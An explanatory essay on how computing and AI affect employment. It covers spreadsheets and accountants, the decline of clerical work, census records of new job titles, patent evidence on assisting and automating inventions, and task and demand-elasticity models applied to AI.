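Many accounts of the spreadsheet say that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The BBC reports these figures as true "today" and credits them to Planet Money, a National Public Radio podcast. The comparison probably ends around 2015, when the episode first ran according to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017), a notice for a repeat broadcast. The BBC does not name the official statistics behind the figures, and the nearest published counts do not provide a single starting figure for the comparison.

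Hunt and Hunt's census table for 1980 has no occupation called "accounting clerk". The closest is bookkeepers, at 1.80 million. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, gives 1.94 million for the same year. Adding payroll clerks, billing clerks and bookkeeping machine operators to the census figure raises it to 2.18 million. The lowest and highest of these totals differ by about 374,000, nearly as much as the decline that Planet Money reports.

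The end date is also a problem, because the household survey adopted a new list of occupations in 1983. Hunt and Hunt stopped their series in 1982 because they could not make later figures consistent. Their series also shows that the number of bookkeepers did not peak in 1980. The survey counted 1.97 million in 1982, when VisiCalc had been on sale for more than two years. The number of bookkeeping clerks has almost certainly fallen since then, but the exact size of the decline depends on which clerks one counts.

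Even if both numbers are right, they need to be compared with the growth in total employment, which rose by about half between 1980 and 2015. If there were about a million accountants in 1980, keeping pace would have added roughly 500,000 jobs, leaving about 100,000 of the 600,000 to be explained by factors that favoured accountants in particular. The same comparison makes the clerks' losses look worse. They started with 1.8 million jobs and would have needed about 2.7 million to keep pace, but had about 1.4 million, a shortfall of 1.3 million.

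The spreadsheet was also only one influence on each number. New rules created work for accountants, and Evans attributes one surge in the hiring of certified public accountants (CPAs, who hold a state licence) to changes in regulation. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for example, made listed companies document and test their financial controls. For bookkeepers, other software probably mattered more than the spreadsheet. Their main task was posting transactions to the ledger rather than changing budgets, and accounting packages did the posting. When a shop's till sends each sale straight to the ledger, nobody needs to copy it. *Decline in office and administrative support work suggests certain tasks and skills* (2022), from the Conference Board, a business research group, attributes the recent fall in the number of financial clerks to integrated sales and bookkeeping systems of this kind.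 Employment of these clerks was about 10 percent lower in 2017–21 than in 2012–16.

So the spreadsheet may have created many jobs for accountants, or it may mainly have kept the profession from declining. The two totals can't show which, because nobody can observe how the American economy would have developed without spreadsheets. The gain has also shrunk since. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports a count showing 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier.

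### A forecast that clerical work would keep growing

Bookkeepers were part of a much larger clerical workforce. Office and administrative support, which also includes secretaries, tellers and customer service staff, grew from under 12 percent of American jobs in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980. By 2019 it had fallen back to its 1950s level, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2022).

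Few people could see this in the mid-1980s. In a review for the National Commission for Employment Policy, a federal body, Hunt and Hunt found "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline to come and rejected two gloomier forecasts. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had assumed, based on a short, unsigned article in a trade journal, that word processors would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 percent. David Roessner had assumed that voice input and artificial intelligence would sharply reduce clerical jobs in banks and insurance companies during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt asked whether anyone seriously wanted to base policy on a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

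Hunt and Hunt's economic argument closely resembles O'Reilly's case for programmers. They argued that cheaper office work would lower prices and lead customers to buy more, whereas the pessimists had assumed a revolution in office equipment but no change in demand for office work. Word processors would encourage people to ask for more drafts, and new products would need more information to produce and sell. They also pointed out that buying, maintaining and learning to use the machines cost money, which would slow their spread. They expected clerical jobs to grow at the average rate for all jobs, or slightly below it.

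They were right that the total would not collapse. Applying the official shares to total employment gives roughly 17 million office support workers in 1980 and 19 million in 2016. But that is growth of about 15 percent, while total employment grew by more than half. In Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, the economist David Deming uses a narrower definition that covers financial clerks, secretaries and other back-office staff. He finds that they fell from 12.7 percent of workers in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2022, which implies a drop from about 12 million people to 11 million.

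Hunt and Hunt had some evidence that office machines would reduce the need for clerks. Finance had invested heavily in office equipment, and it already employed fewer clerks for its size. They treated this as a minor effect because the industry's growth had outweighed it by more than six to one. They also noted that it is easier to see which jobs a machine removes than which jobs a growing economy will create. That is a fair warning to pessimists, but it led them to put too much weight on thirty years of growth, and their data ended just as personal computers were arriving in offices.

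### What office software did between 2007 and 2016

Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, used the text of job adverts to study what happened inside offices when they bought new software, which shares of employment can't show. Burning Glass Technologies collected the adverts from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. Dillender and Forsythe took those for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and searched them for 821 software names, such as Excel, which they sorted into 69 categories.

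Because firms that ask for more software may differ from other firms in other ways, Dillender and Forsythe compared adverts for the same job title at the same firm in the same area at different times. When a firm added one kind of software to an advert, it also asked for about 0.12 more years of experience and was more likely to ask for a degree. They also looked at firms that had mentioned no software in their office support adverts in 2007 and 2010. These firms' educational requirements rose slightly before they first asked for software, rose much more in the year they did, and stayed high afterwards.

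Adverts that named more software also listed more legal, accounting, research and writing work, some of which a paralegal or accountant might once have done. They still listed typing and filing but mentioned less physical work, such as moving materials. But an online advert has no word limit, so an employer can keep listing a task that now takes five minutes a week. Adverts also show what employers want from new staff, which may differ from what existing staff do.

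Dillender and Forsythe compared local labour markets to measure the effect on employment. Because a boom could lead a city both to buy more software and to hire more people, they predicted each area's software use from its mix of industries in 2000 and from how much employers in the rest of the country had begun to require software skills in each occupation. An area's recent economy could not have influenced either of these much. An area with many law firms and insurance offices in 2000 would have high predicted software use, because the jobs in those offices were the ones changing. Dillender and Forsythe repeated the analysis using each area's industries in 1970, before personal computers existed.

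An increase in software use of one standard deviation, a unit based on how widely areas differed in 2007, reduced office support's share of local employment by about one percentage point, or 7 percent. The share of these workers with a college degree rose by at least 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 15 percent. Office support workers with degrees earned 3.4 to 3.8 percent more. Those without degrees probably earned slightly less, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

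Total employment rose by about 1% of the working-age population, which Dillender and Forsythe take as a sign that software made the local economy more productive. This is their least certain finding. When they left out areas with more than a million people, the increase became smaller and statistically insignificant, while the fall in office support remained. Areas with high predicted software use were also growing faster, so some of the extra jobs may have come from that growth.

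The Cleveland Fed's *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025) finds that the share of employment in clerical and sales jobs fell by 6.5 percentage points in expensive cities between 1980 and 2015, and by 2.3 points in affordable ones. This supports the idea that price drove the choice between clerks and software, since software costs about the same in New York as in Montana, but a clerk costs much more in New York.

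### Software and the accountants themselves

Accountants gained from the first generation of spreadsheets, but later software seems to have helped them less. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, combined Census data on 662,815 business graduates with official figures for software spending in each industry from 2009 to 2019. They compared accounting majors with majors in finance or other business subjects.

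In an industry where software spending grew by 11 percent a year, the typical rate, employment of accounting majors rose by 0.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for other business majors and 2.4 percent for finance majors. Growth in software spending was therefore associated with slower job growth for accounting majors, not a decline.

Friedman and colleagues found that where software spending grew, pay for accounting majors was flat or slightly lower, while pay for finance majors rose. The pattern held when they compared people in the same state and year, who faced the same licensing rules, and when they compared accounting and finance majors within the same industry and year. American accounting bodies usually blame the shortage of accountants on limited supply, especially the rule that new CPAs need 150 hours of college credit, about a year more than a normal degree. The pay findings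 suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because employers competing for scarce accountants would have raised pay.

The median finance major earned about $5,000 more than the median accounting major in 2009 and $17,000 more in 2021. Students seem to have noticed, as accounting's share of business graduates fell from 22 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021. Accounting majors with a minor in a technical subject earned more as software spending rose, but only about 2 percent of accounting majors had such a minor. Pay fell for the oldest quarter of accounting majors.

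The study is not directly comparable with the Planet Money figures because it follows people by what they studied, and an accounting major may become a sales manager while a finance major works as an accountant. Its results also show an association, not necessarily causation, since Friedman and colleagues could not assign software to industries at random. But research summarised by the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler points in the same direction. Companies that hired people to build or run AI systems advertised fewer accounting jobs in tax, audit and financial reporting. Those using more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical firm's audit cost about $425,000 less. In these firms, jobs in AI grew partly at the expense of accountants, who had benefited from computing in the 1980s.

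### Whether clerks became accountants

The workers who lost clerical jobs were mostly women without degrees. In 1980, by Hunt and Hunt's count, women made up nearly 80 percent of clerical workers, and more than a third of all employed women did clerical work. Dillender and Forsythe find that when local offices adopted more software, almost all the additional employment went to women with college degrees, whose pay held steady. Women without degrees gained almost no jobs, and their pay fell by about 5 percent. Pay also fell by about 3 percent for men without degrees and 2.3 percent for men with degrees.

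Pay fell most, by about 6 percent, in other occupations where most workers are women and fewer than 40 percent have degrees, such as food preparation and care work. Dillender and Forsythe suggest that women who could no longer find office work competed for these jobs. They compared areas and didn't follow individual workers, so this is an inference, but it fits the wage pattern better than a move into accounting would.

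A bookkeeper in 1980 would have found that move difficult, because accounting jobs normally required a degree and clerks rarely had one. According to the Cleveland Fed, only 9.5 percent of administrative assistants in the New York area had a four-year degree in 1980, and only 6 percent of those outside metropolitan areas did. Some bookkeepers certainly studied at night and qualified, but none of these studies includes a count of them. A 45-year-old clerk would have needed several years of college to compete with graduates half her age.

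Younger women had more time to adjust. Deming describes how automatic switching replaced telephone operators between 1910 and 1940, and later generations of young women became typists and secretaries instead. Something similar probably happened with bookkeeping, as women who might have become clerks went to college and took professional jobs. The share of office support workers with degrees rose from under 1 percent in 1950 to 21 percent in 2015, so even the remaining clerical jobs became harder to get without a degree.

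## Census and firm records of new kinds of work since 1940

Programming and accounting are two of several hundred occupations, and people cite them because they grew. A fairer test would measure how much of today's work, across all occupations, is of a kind that did not exist before computers. The US Census Bureau's list of job titles provides records for such a test, because staff add new titles as they come across them. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared the editions of that list from 1930 to 2018. Google and several foundations helped fund the work.

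### How a job title enters the census list

Census forms ask people to describe their job in their own words. A Census Bureau coder looks up each answer in the Alphabetical Index, a reference book of roughly 30,000 job titles, and assigns it to one of several hundred occupations. When coders keep seeing a title that fits no entry, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, "sommelier" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

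The Census Bureau does not mark new entries in its list of job titles, so Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the one before it. They used software to find near matches, then checked the lists by hand and removed titles that only reworded an old one. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. They kept titles that added a specialty, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement.

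Public census data give the number of people in each occupation but not in each job title. Autor and colleagues therefore estimated the number in new titles with a method from Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009; journal version 2011). If an occupation has 50 titles and 10 of them are new, the method counts a fifth of its workers as doing new work. Across all occupations, this gives the study's best-known estimate, that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that were not in the 1940 index. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

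### What a new title proves

A new entry in the index shows that a fair number of people described their job in the same unfamiliar way and that officials thought it differed from the jobs already listed. The activity itself may be older. People looked after other people's nails long before "fingernail technician" entered the index in 2000, but by then the trade had become large enough for officials to notice.

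The year a job title entered the Census Bureau's index of occupations does not show when the work began. Orville and Wilbur Wright were listed as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and each as an "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. Autor and colleagues also searched digitised books and found that the typical title entered the index during the decade when its use in print peaked, or the decade before. Its use then fell by 20 to 50 percent over the next three to five decades. The bureau rarely deletes a title, so the index does not show which jobs have died out.

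Many new job titles have little to do with technology. Drama therapists and conference planners owe their jobs to changing tastes and rising incomes, so the 60 percent figure is not the share of jobs that technology created.

New job titles are also a poor sign that an occupation will last. Between 1940 and 1980, typists, secretaries, bookkeepers and office machine operators were among the occupations that quickly gained both workers and new titles. After 1980, typists, secretaries and bank tellers added few titles and declined, while software developers, nurses and hairdressers grew.

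The 60 percent figure also depends on the assumption that new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones in the same occupation. Lin tested this with a 1971 survey that recorded workers' jobs in unusual detail. Occupations with more new titles had more workers, and new titles had slightly more workers than old ones.

For 1940, the title method gives a higher share of workers in new kinds of work than people's own job descriptions do. The complete records of that census are now public, so Autor and colleagues could match each person's description to the index. They found 2.6 percent of workers in titles that first appeared in the 1940 edition. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a November 2026 paper by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang that uses the same data, reports that the title method gives 9.7 percent. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that recruits specialists to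 write and grade training data for AI developers.

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) have since counted workers in new jobs directly, using confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, which has the same title, reports that 18 percent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. The title method gives a higher share, 20 percent of work in 2018, even though it counts only titles added since 1990.

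Direct counts may be too low, since a person who writes only "engineer" will match an old title even if her speciality is new. But the 60 percent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the total, because in the 1940 records the occupations with the most new titles tended to have the most people in new work.

### Inventions that assist and inventions that automate

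To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues used the text of all US utility patents (patents for inventions rather than designs) issued between 1920 and 2018. They wanted to separate inventions that assist an occupation, by improving or extending what it produces, from inventions that automate it. They compared each patent with the occupation's job titles in the census index, which indicate what the occupation produces. They also compared it with the occupation's description in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a Labor Department handbook that describes the tasks workers carry out.

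To compare a patent with an occupation, software reduces each text to its nouns and verbs and turns every word into a list of numbers, chosen so that words with related meanings have similar lists. It then averages the lists, giving more weight to distinctive words, and measures how close the patent's average is to the occupation's. In each decade the researchers kept the closest 15 percent of pairs and gave more weight to patents that later patents often cited.

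A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails is similar to the job title "fingernail technician", so it counts as assisting people who do beauty work. A 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment is similar to the tasks of mail handlers, so it counts as automating their work. One patent can do both, as with a system that directly connects hospitals and insurers, which assists computer systems analysts and automates the work of health record technicians. The method is rough. It classes a patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automating laundry work, although the coat only reduces the need for laundering.

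Occupations that attract many assisting patents usually attract many automating ones too, with a correlation of 0.74 for 1980–2018 (1 would be a perfect match). The results therefore depend on the occupations where one kind clearly outnumbered the other. Elevator operators, telegraph operators and typesetters faced mostly automating patents between 1940 and 1980. Bookkeepers faced slightly more assisting patents than automating ones in those years, which fits the growth in their numbers before 1980.

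Inventors may also be drawn to occupations that are already growing, which would make their patents look more helpful than they were. To correct for this, Autor and colleagues predicted each occupation's patents from breakthrough patents two decades earlier, and measured the effect of the predicted part. An occupation with 10 percent more exposure to assisting patents gained about 2 percent more new job titles over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on them.

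The effects on employment went in opposite directions. The table shows, in percent, how much 10 percent more exposure changed an occupation's employment growth over a decade. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Period | Assisting patents | Automating patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.52 (0.24) | −0.28 (0.30) |
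| 1980–2018 | +0.28 (0.09) | −0.51 (0.09) |

Automation's negative effect on demand for labour has grown over the last four decades, while the positive effect of inventions that assist workers has not. But in this table the change between the two periods is within the margin of error. The change is clearer in the simpler estimates, which don't correct for what attracts inventors. In those, the negative effect rises from almost nothing to 0.20 percent and the positive effect falls from 0.21 to 0.08 percent. Autor and colleagues call their measures too novel for firm conclusions about the trend, partly because a patent count from 1950 may not be comparable with one from 2010. The trend agrees with earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who used a different method.

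New kinds of work depend on demand as well as invention. When Chinese imports cut into American manufacturing after 1990, the occupations most affected added fewer new job titles, even after accounting for patents related to their work. Those occupations had not lagged in this way in the two decades before. New titles appeared faster in occupations where an ageing population raised demand, such as practical nursing. Shrinking occupations thus tend to develop fewer new specialities than they otherwise would.

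### Two measures of the pace

The 60 percent figure covers 78 years and does not show how quickly new work arrives. Esposito and Zhang used the same data to calculate the share of labour in each period that was in job titles added since the previous edition. Their estimates differ from similar ones Lin made earlier.

| Year | Autor and colleagues' data | Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | | 8.5% (titles since 1965) |
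| 1990 | 3.8% (titles from the 1980s) | 8.2% (titles since 1977) |
| 2000 | 11.4% (titles from the 1990s) | 4.4% (titles since 1990) |
| 2018 | 9.9% (titles since 2000) | |

Esposito and Zhang estimate that new work tripled between the 1980s and the 1990s, while Lin estimates that it halved. The first estimate would suggest that the personal computer, which reached the mass market in 1977, took about two decades to produce many new kinds of job.

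Some of the gap comes from the lists they used. For 1980 and 1990, Lin compared editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and his 1990 figure covers 14 years of titles instead of ten. For 2000, he switched to the census index, and he warns against comparing his three figures over time.

But the lists cannot explain the gap in 2000, because both estimates compare the 1990 and 2000 editions of the census index. Most of the gap probably comes from the rules for deciding which added titles are really new. Lin used the bureau's own notes on its revisions to rule out recoded and renamed titles, which left 840 new titles out of 30,900. Autor and colleagues relied on matching and checking by hand. Such choices can change the count greatly. Lin made two lists of new titles for 1991 by different procedures, and one had 830 titles while the other had 89.

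Neither series is a safe basis for claiming that new work is speeding up or slowing down. The figure for 2018 looks large because it covers 18 years, but per year it is about half the rate of the 1990s. The bureau also left the index largely unchanged between 2000 and 2010.

Esposito and Zhang also ask whether new work made up for the work that disappeared. They estimate that new titles accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers between 1990 and 2018. Occupations that failed to keep pace with total employment fell short by 29.6 million, so new work was 1.09 times the shortfall. If the title method overstates new work by more than 9 percent, as the direct counts suggest it may, the new jobs did not quite cover the shortfall. Counting only absolute losses, which total 11.1 million, raises the ratio to 2.92. Esposito and Zhang describe both ratios as accounting, since neither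 measures how many jobs automation removed.

### Where new work appears and who gets it

Lin mainly studied where new work appears. In 2000, the places with the largest shares of workers in new jobs were greater Washington, the San Francisco Bay area, Raleigh-Durham and Austin. He compared 363 local areas over three censuses and found that new work appeared mostly in areas that had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries ten years earlier.

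A city's education level and mix of industries had modest but not trivial effects on new work. Workers in cities with a one standard deviation higher earlier share of graduates were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to be in new work than similar workers elsewhere, at a time when between 4 and 9 percent of all workers were. A similar difference in the variety of industries added 0.2 points. Lin suggests that firms with new products want to be near educated customers and near varied businesses that can use those products, although he accepts that cheap access to graduates would produce the same pattern.

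Lin found similar results for recent migrants and for people who had stayed put, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply due to ambitious people moving to such cities. It came mainly from industries that sell beyond their own city, such as manufacturing. New work in local services did not tend to cluster in well-educated places. These results rest on the assumption that an occupation has the same share of new work everywhere, which probably understates the cities' advantage.

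The education of workers in new kinds of jobs has also changed. In 1980, workers with a high school diploma were slightly more likely than others to have a new kind of job. By 1990 and 2000, college graduates were much more likely to. High school graduates still got some of the new jobs, such as installing telecommunications lines, while college graduates became software engineers. Consistent with this shift, Autor and colleagues found that new work between 1940 and 1980 was largely in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since 1980 it has been mostly in well-paid professional jobs and, for people without degrees, in low-paid personal and health services.

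New kinds of work pay better than existing ones. Lin found a premium of 30 percent or more in 1990 and 2000. He compared workers in occupations made up wholly of new titles with similar workers in occupations that had none, so part of the premium comes from higher pay in fields such as computer networking. Autor and colleagues found a premium of 6 percent among workers in the same occupation in 1940.

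Autor and colleagues (2026) attribute the wage premium for new work to scarcity, since few people yet have the skill a new job needs. Workers who have done new work continue to earn more afterwards, but the premium is smaller for older job titles, whose skills more people have learned. They also find that younger and better-educated people are more likely to do new work, even within the same occupation and industry.

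### New firms and old ones

Esposito and Zhang also look for new work in the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, which give employment by the age of the firm. They reason that existing firms use a new technology mainly to do their present work with fewer people, and that new firms create much of the new activity. They use the statistics to follow employment in both groups as computers spread.

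Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year. Firms aged one to five lost an average of 0.44 million a year and older firms lost 0.52 million, so all of the net gain came from new firms. A typical year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their original jobs after five years. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people, or 42 percent of all payroll employees. Firms started before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people than they had in 1978.

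These figures show how much an economy relies on new firms, but they don't isolate the effect of computing. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, because it had none before. New firms replace old ones in any twenty-year period, and the records don't give start dates for firms founded before 1977, so there is no earlier period to compare with. A new restaurant also counts as a new firm, even though its waiters aren't doing a new kind of work.

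A more demanding test compares industries. Esposito and Zhang scored 84 industries on exposure to automation, based on each industry's occupations in 1980 and the automating patents that Autor and colleagues had matched to those occupations. The next table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets.

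| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms that started in 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| All firms | −4.13 (2.13) | −3.46 (9.77) |

By 1982, old firms in the more exposed industries had shrunk relative to other industries, and new firms had barely begun to offset the loss. By 1998, new firms seem to have offset much of it, but the estimate for them is smaller than its standard error, so the true figure could be zero or negative.

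Esposito and Zhang call the losses at old firms precise through the 1980s, but their year-by-year estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level only for 1982 and 1983, when the United States was in or just coming out of a deep recession. The loss at old firms by 1998 is not distinguishable from zero, and it is about half as large if the comparison starts in 1985 instead of 1978. The paper's subtitle, "Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation", implies that this sequence is settled, but only the first half has much support. micro1 has a stake here because it earns its money from work that AI has created and benefits if people expect more such work to follow.

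### The dip and the null result

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of the same sequence for AI. Firms already selling products can use AI to cut labour at once, but they need time to find customers for more output. Entrepreneurs can start new products more easily, but each product takes years to develop before it needs many workers. In the simulation, AI uses computing power 50 percent more efficiently, and starting a project takes 25 percent less of a founder's effort.

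If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which Esposito and Zhang consider closer to the actual pace, hours are down 0.23 percent at their lowest point in the fourth year and recover late in the seventh. After 15 years, they are 0.3 percent higher than they would have been without the improvement.

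The recovery follows partly from Esposito and Zhang's assumptions. In their model, every task AI takes over still needs a fifth of the human time for checking and correction, so people never drop out of production. In a version where firms can expand instantly and new projects are not cheaper to start, hours after 15 years are no higher than before. Hours also stay about half a percent lower if people choose more leisure as their incomes rise. A more capable AI might need much less checking and might itself develop the new products.

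Esposito and Zhang then looked for the sequence in recent data, using Bureau of Labor Statistics records of jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces through the first quarter of 2026. They scored 72 industries by the share of their tasks that a language model could help workers finish in half the time. From the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the typical industry gained jobs at new workplaces equal to 16.2 percent of its 2019 employment and lost jobs at existing workplaces equal to 13.6 percent.

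Exposure to AI made no detectable difference to either figure. An industry with one standard deviation more exposure lost 1.1 percentage points more at existing workplaces and gained 0.2 points more at new ones, each with a standard error of 1.9. These errors are large enough that, at existing workplaces, the data are consistent with anything from an extra loss of nearly 5 points to an extra gain of more than 2.

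Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts almost exactly this if AI spreads over seven years, and that the result would look the same if AI had no effect. The data are, however, evidence against the sudden fall of 4.6 percent. They also cite two studies that find 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in the industries where AI helps most with starting a business. Those studies count registrations and start-ups, which are often tiny, and the jobs have not yet appeared on payrolls.

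The absence of an effect so far is weak evidence about the future, because most businesses don't yet use AI. In November 2025 only 17 percent of American businesses with employees used it in any part of their work, rising to 24 percent by October 2026. Industry totals can also hide changes within an industry, such as a software company hiring engineers while cutting support staff.

### An average over many technologies

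The patent results describe the average effect of thousands of inventions, including dry cleaning, air travel and solar cells, and individual technologies differ greatly from that average. Patents in instruments and information technology leaned most towards assisting occupations, while those in engineering, construction and mining leaned most towards automating them. AI is an information technology, but its effects may differ from those of earlier information technologies and from the overall average.

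The patent study also compares occupations within the same industry. It can show that occupations with many assisting patents grew faster than the others, but not whether the country ended up with more jobs than it would have had without the inventions.

The census also records a new task only if people do it for a living, a limit that matters more for AI than it did for earlier machines. Autor and colleagues accept that automation may create new tasks for machines, which they cannot measure. When wind turbines spread, people had to maintain them, and "wind turbine technician" entered the index in 2010. If AI systems come to do most of the checking and repair that other AI systems need, the census will not record that work. Autor and colleagues leave open whether AI will shift the balance towards automation and, if it does not, what new specialities it will bring.

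## Economic models of when automation creates jobs

Historical records can't show whether AI will affect jobs as past technologies did on average, so economists use models to work out what has to be true for automation to add jobs. This narrows the argument to a few facts about AI, though the models can't forecast the number of AI jobs.

### The task model

Most economists who write about AI and jobs start from the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who named the displacement and reinstatement effects. The model ranks tasks by how good people are at each one compared with machines. In running a payroll, for example, adding up hours is at the machines' end of the ranking, and calming an employee whose pay is wrong is at the people's end. Machines can do the tasks up to a point set by current technology, and only people can do the rest.

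A machine must also be cheaper than a person before a firm will use it. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and takes six minutes to match a time sheet to a payment, the task costs $3. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* measures AI's cost per acceptable result, including computing, failed attempts and the time a person spends checking. If the computing costs 20 cents and the check takes two minutes, the total is $1.20 and the firm switches to AI. If the check takes six minutes, the total is $3.20 and the firm keeps the clerk, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

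When technology improves, the limit moves along the line, with three effects on work. In the payroll department described earlier, machines took over 200 of the clerks' 400 weekly hours (displacement) and new tasks added 60 (reinstatement), leaving 260. The third is the productivity effect, in which payroll becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it or spend what they save on other things that people make. If the department processes 20 percent more payroll, it needs 312 hours. It would have to process 54 percent more to get back to 400.

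The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk displaces as many hours of work as one that is almost free, but it barely lowers the price of the product. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". A mediocre AI system can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one, as long as people keep some of the tasks.

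*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) assumes that people do new tasks better or more cheaply than machines, so new tasks always raise the demand for labour in its model. In a 2018 version of the model, automation can also correct itself. It makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from automating the next task and more from creating tasks for people. If machines are cheap enough compared with wages, this correction fails and machines end up doing everything.

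Acemoglu and Restrepo also applied the model to American industries. They measured changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers and removed the part that prices could explain. They counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. By this measure, displacement has sped up over the last three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement has weakened. They did not observe tasks directly, and their estimates leave out displacement and reinstatement that cancel out within an industry, but the trend matches the patent evidence.

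### Demand that grows and then runs out

The task model leaves open how much more people will buy when a product gets cheaper. James Bessen, the economist and historian of the Lowell mills whom O'Reilly cites, studies this question in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). He assumes that competition keeps the price of cloth equal to the cost of the labour needed to make it, so the price is the wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent. If the elasticity of demand is 2, customers then buy 2 percent more cloth, and the industry needs about 1 percent more workers. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only half a percent more, and the industry needs about half a percent fewer workers.

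His explanation for why elasticity changes goes back to a French engineer, Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people have many uses for stone and value some more than others. The same is true of cloth. Someone who can barely afford one set of clothes will buy much more cloth as the price falls, first for a second set and later for curtains. Someone who already has plenty of clothes and curtains will hardly buy any more. So an industry can add workers for decades as its product gets cheaper, then start losing them even though its technology is improving in the same way as before.

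Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three American products near the beginning and end of their histories.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. Later, similar productivity gains reduced employment. Production jobs in cotton and synthetic weaving fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, in textiles mainly after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

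He calls the elasticities very rough, and three industries are a small sample. His curves fit the history closely, but consumption, prices and incomes all moved fairly steadily for a century or more, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The most useful lesson for AI is that an industry's past growth doesn't show when demand will run out. Employment in car making peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles did. When O'Reilly says that the world is nowhere near having all the software it wants, he is in effect comparing software to cotton in the nineteenth century, when much of the demand was still unmet. He may well be right, but sixty years of growth in programming doesn't prove that demand for software is still far from met.

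Bessen's argument also depends on machines not replacing people completely, a condition that matters more now than when he wrote. If they do, demand for the product no longer creates work. He thought complete replacement was rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. He limited his analysis to the ten or twenty years after he wrote, when he expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs, because the AI of the time failed badly at many things that people do.

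### A worked example with software

In Bessen's formula, labour is the only cost. AI also needs computing power, and including its cost changes the result. Suppose the wage is 1 per hour and the price of software equals its cost. Before AI, a unit of software takes one hour of work, so it costs 1, and customers buy one unit. With AI, each unit takes half an hour of work and computing that costs 0.1, so its price is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy 0.6 to the power of −1.5, or 2.15 units. Total labour is 2.15 × 0.5 = 1.08 hours, 8 percent more than before AI.

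| Hours per unit | Price | Total labour, elasticity 1.5 | Total labour, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, every improvement in AI reduces the amount of work. With an elasticity of 1.5, the first improvements add work and later ones remove it. Total labour peaks when a unit takes 0.2 hours, returns to its starting level at about 0.07 hours, and is 73 percent below it at 0.01 hours. At that point customers buy about 27 times as much software as before AI, but each unit takes only a hundredth of the labour.

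Labour eventually falls because the price can't drop below 0.1, the cost of the computing. Once computing makes up most of the price, saving another minute of human time hardly makes the software cheaper, so it brings in few new customers. Saving labour adds jobs only while the elasticity times labour's share of the cost exceeds one. With an elasticity of 1.5, that share must be above two-thirds. The usual claim that an elasticity above one is enough holds only when labour is the whole cost.

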